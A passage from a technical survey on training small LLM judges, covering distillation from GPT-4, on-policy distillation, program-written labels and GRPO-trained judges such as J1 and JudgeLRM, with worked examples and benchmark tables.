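The Prometheus project, which began in 2023, gave each training example its own scoring rubric, with feedback and scores from GPT-4. Prometheus 2 (2024) covered both pointwise and pairwise judging by training a separate model on each and merging their weights. In experiments by Zangooei and colleagues, this approach did worse than joint training.

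### How a student can outscore its teacher

The JudgeLM results are from 2023, when Vicuna-13B without fine-tuning failed to produce a pair of scores for 77% of the questions. The judges in the table had no reference answer. The last column reports results on PandaLM, a test set labelled by people.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
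| GPT-3.5, prompted | 73.8% | 68.9% | 63.0% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 81.1% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| JudgeLM-13B | 84.3% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| JudgeLM-33B | 89.0% | 91.4% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | not applicable | 85.8% | 66.5% |

The size of the student mattered more than the amount of data. In a separate comparison, the 33-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of pairs after training on 3,500 judgments, and the 7-billion-parameter model on 83.7% after training on 100,000. The best 33-billion-parameter version reached 90.1%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as higher than the 82% agreement between people in MT-Bench. This comparison does not show that the judge was better than a person, because MT-Bench has different questions and the 90.1% measures agreement with GPT-4.

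In the last column, the 13- and 33-billion-parameter students agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did. (The GPT-4 figure comes from the earlier PandaLM paper, so the two comparisons may have used different prompts.) A student can outscore its teacher when some of the teacher's errors are random. Suppose the teacher judges 100 pairs like the coat question and gets 80 right, with no pattern to the 20 errors. The student can't predict which 20 are wrong, so its training loss is lowest when it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 for every pair. If it then always picks the more probable verdict, it gets all 100 right.

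This does not work for errors that follow a pattern. If the teacher picks the wrong answer whenever that answer is much longer, the student can learn to do the same. A later section covers such inherited bias. Developers can partly correct for position bias during training. GPT-4 changed its verdict on about 14% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, but training on the swapped copies taught JudgeLM to keep the same verdict.

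Agreement with the teacher cannot measure any of these improvements, because every case where the student is right and the teacher is wrong counts as a student error.

### Verdicts, critiques and token probabilities

A student can copy three things from its teacher, and they require different access.

| Target | Example for the coat question | Access to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "B" | Any text interface |
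| Verdict and critique | "The second discount applies to 40 euros, so B is correct" | Any text interface |
| Token probabilities | 0.8 for "B" and 0.2 for "A", with similar figures for each token of a critique | The teacher's weights, or an interface that returns probabilities, and usually a shared vocabulary |

Some commercial APIs return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. That is enough for a choice between A and B, but getting full probabilities over a critique generally requires open weights. If the teacher and student split text into different tokens, matching their probabilities takes extra work.

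To copy probabilities, a developer usually minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]

Here q is the teacher's distribution, p is the student's, and v runs over the vocabulary. If the teacher gives B a probability of 0.8 and A 0.2, and the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. It reaches zero when the student also gives B 0.8. Training on the written verdict "B" would instead push the student's probability for B towards 1 on that example, as if the choice had been obvious. Matching the teacher's distribution helps less when the teacher reasons before its verdict, because the verdict token then mostly repeats a decision already made in the text.

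A critique shows the student what the verdict depends on, but it does not always make the verdict more accurate. Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM-7B on 3,500 examples, once to write its scores first and once to write its explanation first. Agreement with GPT-4 was almost the same, at 75.9% with scores first and 75.5% with the explanation first. Writing the explanation first did make the order-dependent verdicts less lopsided. They favoured the first answer in 15.1% of pairs and the second in 10.6%, compared with 19.8% and 6.7% when the scores came first. The researchers kept the scores first so that the judge could stop before writing the explanation, which cut the time for 5,000 pairs on eight GPUs from 50 minutes to 3.

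More recent evidence favours reasoning traces, though it comes from classification rather than judging. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026) removed layers and neurons from Qwen3-32B and trained the smaller models to reproduce the original's labels for financial headlines in 35 classes. They compared training on labels alone with training on reasoning traces that end in a label. They also compared using LoRA to imitate the original model's text with updating most of the smaller model's weights to match the original's full token probabilities.

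To keep the long traces from dominating the loss, the researchers averaged the two parts separately:

L = λ · (mean loss on the label) + (1 − λ) · (mean loss on the trace)

With λ = 0.5, the label accounts for half of the loss however long the trace is. Training on traces without this weighting was unstable.

In students half the size of the teacher, training on traces with full probabilities gave the best macro-F1 and needed the fewest examples. Full probabilities for the label alone were the least reliable target. Accuracy peaked at 50,000 to 100,000 examples and collapsed at 400,000. In students with about 5 billion parameters, 16% of the teacher's count, macro-F1 was 0.52 after training with LoRA to copy labels and 0.71 after training on traces with full probabilities. It rose to 0.78 when the researchers shrank the model in four stages and retrained it after each.

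The gap between the 0.52 and 0.71 students overstates the value of the trace, because they also differ in their use of probabilities and in the number of weights updated. In a closer comparison, two LoRA students at half size both improved quickly in macro-F1 and then levelled off. As the training set grew, class probabilities got worse for the student trained on traces but kept improving for the one trained on labels, though the two also used different LoRA settings. A developer who ranks answers by p(YES) should therefore check the probabilities as well as the verdicts after training on traces.

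The same experiments show that a teacher's labels can change between sessions even with random sampling turned off. When Qwen3-32B reasoned at length, its labels from two sessions matched only about 88% of the time, because small rounding differences grew over hundreds of tokens.

Full probability distributions may also be unnecessary for some uses of a judge. *SAJA* (2026), which adjusts a judge's outputs to match human ratings without distillation, achieved a correlation with those ratings of 0.36 using coarse rubric scores and 0.37 using full probability distributions.

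A student that only needs to give verdicts can be a classifier instead of a model that generates text. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check claims and uses Qwen3-32B as a judge for five of its seven rewards, which takes up most of the computing power. In one experiment, the researchers replaced that judge with a 400-million-parameter encoder and eight small classifiers, each for one judging task, such as deciding whether a question is answerable. They trained the classifiers on verdicts the large judge had given in earlier runs, between 1,200 and 250,000 per task. Training all eight took about 24 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. Such a student needs little computing power to run, but it can judge only the tasks it was trained for.

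### Training on the student's own critiques

In all of these methods, the student learns from text that another model wrote, but when it judges, it has to continue from text it wrote itself. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Suppose the student's critique of the coat answers mistakenly begins, "Response A is right to add the two discounts." A good teacher rarely writes such a sentence, so the training data hardly ever shows how to recover from it. The student is likely to build on the mistake and choose A.

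On-policy distillation reduces it by letting the student write the critique during training. The teacher writes nothing. It processes the student's text and computes, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. The student then moves towards those probabilities by minimising the reverse KL divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The symbols mean the same as before, but the student's distribution p now comes first.

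Suppose the student has written "The second discount applies to" and the next token can only be "40" or "50".

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(teacher / student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "40" | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.81 |
| "50" | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.79 |

The divergence is 0.4 × (−0.81) + 0.6 × 1.79 = 0.75. If the student writes "50", the training signal is −1.79 and makes that token less likely in this context. If it writes "40", the signal is +0.81 and makes the token more likely. The signal targets the exact word where the critique went wrong, whereas a reward for the final verdict applies equally to every token of the critique.

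The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence affects what the student learns. Suppose the teacher gives two phrasings equal probability and the student uses one of them 99% of the time. The reverse KL is 0.64, while the forward KL is 1.61. If the teacher instead gives one token 99% and the student splits evenly between the two, the reverse KL is 1.61 and the forward KL is 0.64. Reverse KL therefore lets a small model settle on one acceptable phrasing, but penalises it heavily for producing text that the teacher gives very low probability.

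The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which rules out teachers that return only text. Those probabilities must also be sensible after a sentence the teacher would never have written. If the teacher continues the student's bad argument, the student learns little.

### Combining three specialist judges

*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies on-policy distillation to judges that write a critique before a pairwise verdict. Unusually, the teachers are no larger than the student. The researchers trained three copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, one each on mathematics, code and safety, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model as the student. It critiqued pairs from all three areas, and the specialist in each area supplied the probabilities for distillation.

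The aim was to avoid interference between subjects. A model trained only on mathematics judged 96.4% of the mathematics pairs in RewardBench correctly. Accuracy on those pairs fell to 94.0% when the training data also included code, and to 92.6% when it included both code and safety.

Mathematics critiques are long and made up 63% of the generated tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety, so mathematics dominated the loss. The researchers also improved the student by reweighting the tokens to give each subject a chosen share of the loss. With equal shares, for example, a mathematics token would count 0.53 times and a safety token 2.26 times. Without reweighting, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on code, 2.5 points lower on safety, and almost the same on mathematics.

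The researchers also put written evaluation criteria in the teachers' prompts but not in the student's, so that the student would learn to apply them unprompted. This added 1.7 points overall, while the average critique grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens.

The main comparison is with reinforcement learning on the same 74,000 labelled pairs, with the three datasets mixed together. Each figure below is an average over whichever of the mathematics, code and safety parts a benchmark has.

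| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Mixed training | RM-OPD | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, untrained | Mixed training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 65.1% | 70.1% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
| RewardBench | 77.2% | 89.1% | 91.5% | 81.8% | 89.5% | 91.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 54.8% | 61.6% | 69.1% | 45.3% | 68.6% | 74.7% |
| JudgeBench | 57.9% | 57.8% | 69.3% | 58.6% | 69.0% | 73.1% |

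RM-OPD beat mixed training on all four benchmarks with both models. The largest gain was 11.5 points on JudgeBench, but the mathematics and code parts contain only 90 and 73 pairs, so this amounts to 12 more correct verdicts in mathematics and 7 in code. On a wider set of 12 tests, the DeepSeek student averaged 79.5%, compared with 79.1% when the matching specialist judged each subject. The single student therefore did about as well as its three specialist teachers overall, and clearly better only in safety.

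Outside the three subjects, RM-OPD scored 61.0% on general chat, compared with 58.1% for mixed training and 59.4% for the untrained model. On pairs of creative writing, it scored 65.0%, lower than the 67.7% for mixed training.

Su and colleagues did not compare their student with one fine-tuned on critiques from the same specialists, so some of their gains may come from training the specialists separately rather than from using the student's own text. RM-OPD also uses the data twice, first to train the specialists and then to train the student. The second stage needs no labels, but the specialists' verdicts still depend on the labels used in the first.

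### Labelling with programs

Distillation from a commercial model usually requires one call per label. *Codifying the Judge* (Huang, Qiu and Sala, 2026) reduces the number of calls by having a large model write programs that label the data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 short Python functions for each dataset. Each function takes a question and a response and returns a score for one quality, such as relevance, readability or specific evidence. The prompt given to Claude describes the quality and includes ten labelled examples.

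To compare two responses, the system rescales a function's scores to between 0 and 1 and subtracts:

d = s₁ − s₂

The function counts as a vote for the first response if d is above a threshold τ, and for the second if d is below −τ. Otherwise it does not count. The researchers used up to 500 labelled pairs per dataset to set the thresholds, discard functions that did worse than chance and keep the best of the rest. They kept 8 functions for the Prometheus data and 21 for JudgeLM. A statistical model then weighted the votes by each function's estimated accuracy.

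On five datasets, the programs averaged 78.1% accuracy, close to Qwen2.5-3B at 78.7%. Each function scores one response at a time, so the order of the responses cannot affect the result. But the functions measure features of the text, such as shared words, sentence length and the presence of numbers. These features cannot confirm that the coat costs 36 euros, and a function that rewards written-out steps could easily give the wrong answer a higher score.

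The researchers then used the programs to relabel 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets and trained Qwen2.5-3B as a score-only reward model. The loss was −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the response labelled better and r₂ is the score of the other response. They compared the result with the same model trained on GPT-4's labels.

| Training pairs | Labels | API cost | Accuracy on the same dataset | RewardBench |
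|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus | Programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM | Programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

The programs were about 50 times cheaper on one dataset and 45 times cheaper on the other, and the students they trained gained 3.60 and 4.05 points on RewardBench. The students also beat the programs that labelled their data, which scored 88.8% on Prometheus and 81.1% on JudgeLM. This result is consistent with training averaging out some of the programs' errors.

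Including the cost of labelling reduces the saving to a little over twentyfold. GPT-4 had labelled the 500 pairs used to select the programs, and at the rates in the table those labels would cost about $9 for Prometheus and $7 for JudgeLM, more than the programs themselves. Some of that cost may be avoidable, because accuracy barely changed when the researchers fitted the vote weights on 5% of the pairs, although they had already used the full set to choose the programs.

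The RewardBench gains are also weaker evidence than they appear. Guessing would score about 50%, so all four students are poor judges, and Selene Mini reached 89.1% on the same benchmark. On the hard chat questions, the Prometheus student trained on program labels scored 30.0%, against 38.8% for the one trained on GPT-4's labels. For the JudgeLM students, 1.8 points of the 4.05-point gain came from one set of mathematics pairs, on which accuracy rose from 83.0% to 97.5%. In that set, people wrote the correct solutions and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a judge can do well by recognising the writing style.

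## Reinforcement learning with a checkable verdict

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the judge learns from text it has written itself. Training repeats four steps:

1. The judge reads the prompt and writes several reasoning traces, each ending in a verdict. Random sampling makes the traces differ.
2. A program extracts each verdict and compares it with the label. A match earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
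3. The training program makes the better-rewarded traces more probable and the others less probable.
4. The updated judge writes new traces for the next batch of prompts.

### The GRPO advantage

Most judges trained this way use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for solving mathematics problems. GRPO compares each trace with the others written for the same prompt and gives it an advantage:

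Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of trace i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all rewards in the group. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in a trace gets the same advantage.

Suppose the judge writes eight traces for the coat question and five end with "B", the correct verdict. The mean reward is 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each correct trace gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29.

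| Correct verdicts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct trace | Advantage of each wrong trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | no wrong traces |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage. If all eight verdicts are correct, every reward equals the mean and the judge learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if all eight are wrong, a weakness that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. Easy pairs therefore waste computing time. A judge with a 90% chance of being right on a pair will get every verdict right in 59% of groups of five and 43% of groups of eight.

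Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all traces reach the same verdict. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division, and a variant called Dr. GRPO does so. However, a rare success on a hard prompt then counts for less. If only one of eight verdicts is correct, the advantage of that trace falls from 2.65 to 0.875.

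For each trace, the training program then maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD

where ρ is the trace's current probability divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits. If ε is 0.2, a correct trace brings no further benefit once it has become 20% more probable, which prevents one batch from changing the judge too much. D is the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training holds the judge to that copy.

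Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that the model already produces some of the time. In *DeepSeekMath*, it made a majority vote over the model's answers more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one of those answers was right.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning is sound. Suppose one trace calculates a price of 36 euros and correctly chooses B, while another chooses B because "shorter answers are usually better". If five of the eight verdicts are correct, both traces get an advantage of +0.77, and training makes the remark about short answers more probable along with the rest of its trace.

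Lucky guesses are far more common in judging than in mathematics, because a judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, while a guessed answer to a math problem is rarely correct.

Training still tends to favour careful reasoning because it reaches the right verdict more often. Suppose half the traces are careful and end correctly 90% of the time, while the other half are careless and end correctly 60% of the time. The overall rate is 75%, so the average advantage is about +0.35 for careful traces and −0.35 for careless ones. This difference disappears if a shortcut matches the labels as often as careful reasoning does. For example, if the longer response is the better one in 90% of the training pairs, always choosing it earns as much reward as careful reasoning.

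Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often judges give the same reasons as human experts. One prompt asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that the experts preferred. The experts gave four reasons, including that the other response broke the limit and left out the game's name. o3 gave three of these reasons, while the smaller o3-mini gave none and instead praised the emoji and a heading that merely claimed the advertisements were under 100 characters.

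Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini and o3 were about equally accurate, but o3-mini matched the experts' reasons little more than half as often. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained their own judges and found that agreement with the experts' reasons declined when the reward depended only on the verdict.

### J1 and EvalPlanner

For some tasks, a program can supply the labels. *JURIST* (2026), for example, trains small judges of computer code with GRPO and finds the correct verdict by running each candidate program against test cases. General questions have no such test, so *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains on constructed pairs.

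J1 used about 22,000 pairs and no human preference labels. It built about 17,000 of them from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using the altered-instruction method described earlier. The other 5,000 came from the MATH dataset, and in each of these pairs the better response reaches the answer in the key and the worse one does not. The small judge started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It wrote five traces per prompt, and each trace received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise.

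The pairs came from an earlier project at Meta, EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*. EvalPlanner learns from the same labels through DPO. Before seeing the responses, the judge writes a plan for evaluating answers to the question. It then applies the plan to the pair. For each pair, the model writes five plans and applies each one eight times, four in each order of the responses. Traces that reach the correct verdict become chosen outputs, and the others become rejected ones.

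EvalPlanner starts with supervised fine-tuning on correct traces from 5,000 pairs, followed by a round of DPO on the same pairs. The updated model generates traces for the remaining pairs, and a second round of DPO trains on those. The training traces therefore come from only two versions of the model, while GRPO collects new traces throughout training.

The table gives results for 8-billion-parameter models. PPE is a large benchmark with two parts, one labelled by human votes and the other by checkable answers. RM-Bench tests whether a judge notices small errors and ignores style, and FollowBenchEval tests whether it notices when a response fails to follow instructions. The last two rows give position-consistent accuracy, where guessing would score 25%.

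| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | EvalPlanner-8B | J1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 56.4% | 55.5% | 60.3% |
| PPE Correctness | 54.7% | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| RewardBench | 69.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| RM-Bench | 54.0% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| JudgeBench | 32.3% | 30.2% | 42.0% |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2% | 45.3% | 48.3% |

J1 did better on all six tests. The clearest gap was on JudgeBench, where it judged about 41 more of the 350 pairs correctly. EvalPlanner did worse than the untrained model on three of the six tests. J1's RewardBench score is probably a little high, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep.

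The prompt's instructions do not explain J1's advantage. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with a prompt that asked for a plan first, as in EvalPlanner, it scored 85.8% on RewardBench and 44.3% on JudgeBench. The two methods were closer at 70 billion parameters, where EvalPlanner scored 93.8% on RewardBench and 56.6% on JudgeBench, and J1 scored 93.3% and 60.0%.

J1 also outperformed a version of the same Llama model trained on 800,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. That version scored 73.7% on RewardBench and 30.5% on JudgeBench, but it was trained on traces of general reasoning, not judging specifically.

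During training, J1's traces settled at around 500 tokens. Whitehouse and colleagues observed the judge listing criteria, writing a reference answer and rechecking the responses. The prompt includes instructions to give criteria, compare the responses in detail and, where useful, write a reference answer, so reinforcement learning alone did not produce all of these behaviours.

### Rewarding consistent verdicts

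When the two responses appear in random order, a judge that always picks the first is right half the time and collects half of the available rewards. Whitehouse and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train on both orders of every pair. The other was a consistency reward, which keeps both orders in the same batch and rewards the judge only when it is right in both, so a judge that always picks the first response gets no reward.

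J1 also has a pointwise version, which avoids position bias because it sees only one response at a time. Pointwise training usually needs a labelled score for each response, but this version used only the pairwise labels. The judge gave each of the two responses a separate score from 0 to 10, and earned a reward if the better one scored higher. For the coat question, scores of 4 for A and 7 for B would earn the same reward as 8 and 9. The judge therefore learns to rank responses, but the labels don't define what level of quality a given score represents.

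The "undecided" columns count pairs on which a pairwise judge changed its verdict when the order of the responses was swapped, or a pointwise judge gave both responses the same score.

| 8-billion-parameter judge | PPE Correctness, position-consistent accuracy | PPE Correctness, undecided | JudgeBench, position-consistent accuracy | JudgeBench, undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, untrained | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
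| Pairwise J1, one random order | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Pairwise J1, both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
| Pairwise J1, consistency reward | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
| Pointwise, untrained | 42.9% | 25.1% | 46.3% | 26.9% |
| Pointwise J1 | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |

On PPE Correctness, training on both orders made almost no difference by itself. Adding the consistency reward raised position-consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9% and cut changed verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7%.

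The consistency reward made the judge steadier but no better at recognising the better response. Its plain accuracy on PPE Correctness was 58.4% in one order and 58.2% in the other, compared with 59.2% and 58.4% without the reward. The share of pairs it got wrong in both orders follows from these figures:

wrong in both = 100 − (accuracy in one order) − (accuracy in the other) + (accuracy in both)

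This share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Some verdicts that had depended on the order became consistently right, and others became consistently wrong.

The pointwise judge's advantage is also smaller than it first appears. If a coin toss settled its ties, its accuracy would be 53.8 + 9.4/2 = 58.5%, about the same as the pairwise judge's plain accuracy. Position-consistent accuracy heavily penalises a pairwise judge whose verdicts change when the responses are swapped, but it penalises a pointwise judge with few ties only slightly. When Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 32 traces per judgment, the two were also close, at 60.7% for averaged pointwise scores and 61.9% for a majority vote of pairwise verdicts.

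The choice between a pointwise and a pairwise judge depends more on how the developer will use it. A pointwise judge is better suited to ranking many responses. A pairwise judge that sees each pair in both orders has to make two judgments per pair, but a verdict that changes with the order is a useful warning that the judge cannot tell the responses apart.

### Format, penalties and graded rewards

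Whitehouse and colleagues also tested two additions to J1's basic reward: a penalty for wrong verdicts and a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags.

| Reward | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict only | 60.3% | 59.2% | 85.7% | 42.0% | 73.4% | 48.3% |
| With penalty for wrong verdicts | 60.0% | 59.1% | 85.4% | 44.9% | 70.8% | 42.0% |
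| With format reward | 60.2% | 58.3% | 85.6% | 40.3% | 71.8% | 49.3% |

Neither addition raised the simple average over the six tests, which was 61.5% with the basic reward alone, 60.4% with the penalty and 60.9% with the format reward.

The penalty's effect is odd, because a penalty should make almost no difference in GRPO. With five correct verdicts out of eight, rewards of 1 and −1 have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.968, so the advantages are still +0.77 and −1.29. The penalty can matter only if some outputs get a third value, for example because they contain no readable verdict. Much of the 6.3-point drop on FollowBenchEval, or 13 of its 205 pairs, may therefore be chance variation between training runs. Other differences of a few points in the table may also be due to chance.

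A format reward also drops out of the advantage when every trace in a group follows the format, so it should help only a judge that sometimes breaks the format. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit from penalising traces in the wrong format. Without the penalty, RewardBench accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.6% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and from 90.5% to 79.4% for a 32-billion-parameter judge.

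They also tried a reward for predicting how strongly annotators preferred the better response, on a scale from 1 to 3. It slightly improved the 32-billion-parameter judge at a low weight but made the smaller one worse. At a higher weight, the smaller judge's accuracy fell to 78.3%.

When a judge is trained with several rewards, adding them up can hide what a trace did well. A correct verdict in the wrong format and a wrong verdict in the right format might both total 1. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a compact judge, avoids this by computing a separate advantage for each reward and then combining the advantages. A mistake that only one trace makes then counts heavily against it, even if that trace does well on everything else.

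### Offline and online training

DPO trains the judge offline, on traces collected beforehand, while GRPO trains it online, on traces the judge generates during training. Huang, He and colleagues compared the two methods using the same starting models and human preference labels. They first fine-tuned each model on 707 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

The offline version uses a second model, the critic, trained to write an argument for whatever verdict it is given. If the judge chooses B for the coat question, the critic writes an argument for A, which becomes the rejected output. If the judge chooses A, the critic writes an argument for B, which becomes the chosen output. The judge then trains on these pairs with DPO and cross-entropy together. The online version uses GRPO.

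| Training | Llama-3-8B, RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 77.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on verdicts alone | 54.6% | 83.5% |
| Offline | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Online | 84.1% | 85.3% |

The online version scored 0.9 and 2.0 points higher than the offline one, so most of the improvement did not depend on collecting new traces during training. For Qwen, fine-tuning on bare verdicts did as well as the offline method and came within two points of the online one, but it made Llama much worse. On HH-RLHF, a different set of human preferences, Qwen reached 77.0% after fine-tuning on bare verdicts and 82.0% with the better version of Think-J.

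The choice of online algorithm mattered more. PPO, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards, reached 73.2% with Llama. REINFORCE++, which also doesn't use one, reached 84.0%, almost the same as GRPO.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, combine a correctness check with supervised fine-tuning. A 72-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes eight judgments for each training example, and the researchers discard those with the wrong verdict. This filtering is called rejection sampling. The smaller judge learns to reproduce the remaining traces, with an extra loss on the verdict token:

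L = max(0, γ − log p(right) + log p(wrong))

The researchers derive this loss from a policy gradient, the general method that GRPO builds on. They set γ to 10. If the judge gives B a probability of 0.9 and A 0.1, the loss is 10 − 2.2 = 7.8, and it reaches zero only when B is about 22,000 times as probable as A. The loss therefore pushes the judge towards near-certainty even when the two answers are close in quality, which could make its verdict probabilities useless for ranking answers.

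The extra loss raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average score on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1. About two-thirds of that gain came from one benchmark, RMB, where the score rose from 68.1 to 73.9. Two other forms of the loss barely changed the average.

Although the CompassJudger-2 paper's title refers to verifiable rewards, its method is closer to distillation with a filter, because the judge never learns from its own traces. Its supervision comes partly from the 72-billion-parameter model and partly from the labels used to check that model. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's score from 79.7% to 91.0% on RewardBench and from 23.2% to 63.1% on JudgeBench. Some of the JudgeBench gain may come from familiar material, because the training data include judgments of answers to knowledge benchmarks such as MMLU, and JudgeBench uses questions from the related MMLU-Pro.

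### Where supervised fine-tuning helps less

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same labels, the 100,000 GPT-4 judgments collected for JudgeLM. Each label has two scores from 1 to 10, which allows a graded reward. The judge gets 2 points for ranking the responses as GPT-4 did and loses 1.5 otherwise. It can get up to 1 more point for matching the scores closely, and 0.2 for separating the responses by at least as much as GPT-4 did. The judge also gets a format reward.

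Suppose GPT-4 gave A a 3 and B a 9 for the coat question. A judge that gives them 4 and 8 gets a reward of 2 for matching GPT-4's ranking and 0.6 because its scores are within two points of GPT-4's in total, but no bonus for the separation between them. A judge that reverses the ranking, with scores of 8 and 4, gets a penalty of 1.5. In this experiment, removing the rewards for close scores and separation lowered agreement with people on the PandaLM test set from 78.3% to 75.8%.

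| Judge, trained from Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement with GPT-4 | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.9% | 64.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.6% |
| GRPO | 83.7% | 78.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved agreement with people by 4.7 points over fine-tuning, but agreement with GPT-4 by only 1.7 points, even though GPT-4 produced all the labels. The judge trained with GRPO reasons before scoring, which may have kept it from copying some of GPT-4's errors.

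To see where supervised fine-tuning helped least, Chen and colleagues then sorted the PandaLM questions into five domains and had a language model rate how much reasoning each comparison needed.

| Domain | Comparisons that need reasoning | Gain in F1 from supervised fine-tuning | GRPO's lead over fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 6.7% | +15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | +8.4 | +1.7 |
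| Search | 18.5% | +14.1 | +2.3 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | +3.6 | +4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | +5.6 | +4.5 |

Fine-tuning generally helped less in domains with more reasoning, but five data points are weak evidence. The fitted line explains 53% of the variation (R² = 0.53), and five unrelated points would fit a line at least that well about one time in six. GRPO's lead over fine-tuning is much more closely related to the amount of reasoning (R² = 0.95).

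The reasoning ratings are also doubtful. In one example, the rater scored a comparison of two answers to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 at 3 out of 10 for how much reasoning it needed, and gave x = 2 as a solution. Substituting 2 gives −20, not 0, so the rater made a mistake on a comparison it had rated as easy to reason through.

GRPO also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the responses. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 84.5% of pairs, up from 77.1% before training. Chen and colleagues compared this result with an early version of JudgeLM, but the finished JudgeLM-7B was almost as consistent as JudgeLRM. JudgeLRM's remaining errors favoured the second response about twice as often as the first.

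### J1 against later judges

Newer judges, some of them smaller, outperform J1. The most direct comparison is on RM-Bench. The second and third judges in the table come from *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

| Judge | Parameters | Training signal | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1-Llama-8B | 8 billion | Verdict only | 73.4% |
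| Qwen3-4B with Dr. GRPO | 4 billion | Verdict only | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with self-distillation | 4 billion | Annotators' written reasons | 84.7% |
| J1-Llama-70B | 70 billion | Verdict only | 82.7% |
| Judge of Wang, Liu and colleagues | 30 billion | Verdict and annotators' reasons | 87.1% |

Differences of two or three points between papers mean little. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 88.6% on RM-Bench when Whitehouse and colleagues tested it and 86.0% when Hong and colleagues did.

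The 8.5-point gap between the first two rows is too large to explain in this way. Both judges learned only from whether their verdicts were correct, so the reward doesn't explain it either. But the newer judge started from a stronger model and trained on human preferences instead of constructed pairs. J1's training improved its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, by 19.4 points on RM-Bench. Its modest score by current standards therefore reflects that model more than the method, which Hong and colleagues still describe as the dominant way to train judges.

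J1's 42.0% on JudgeBench also looks low now. Wang, Liu and colleagues' judge reached 82.0%, and *JudgeBench* (2024) lists 80.9% for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting.

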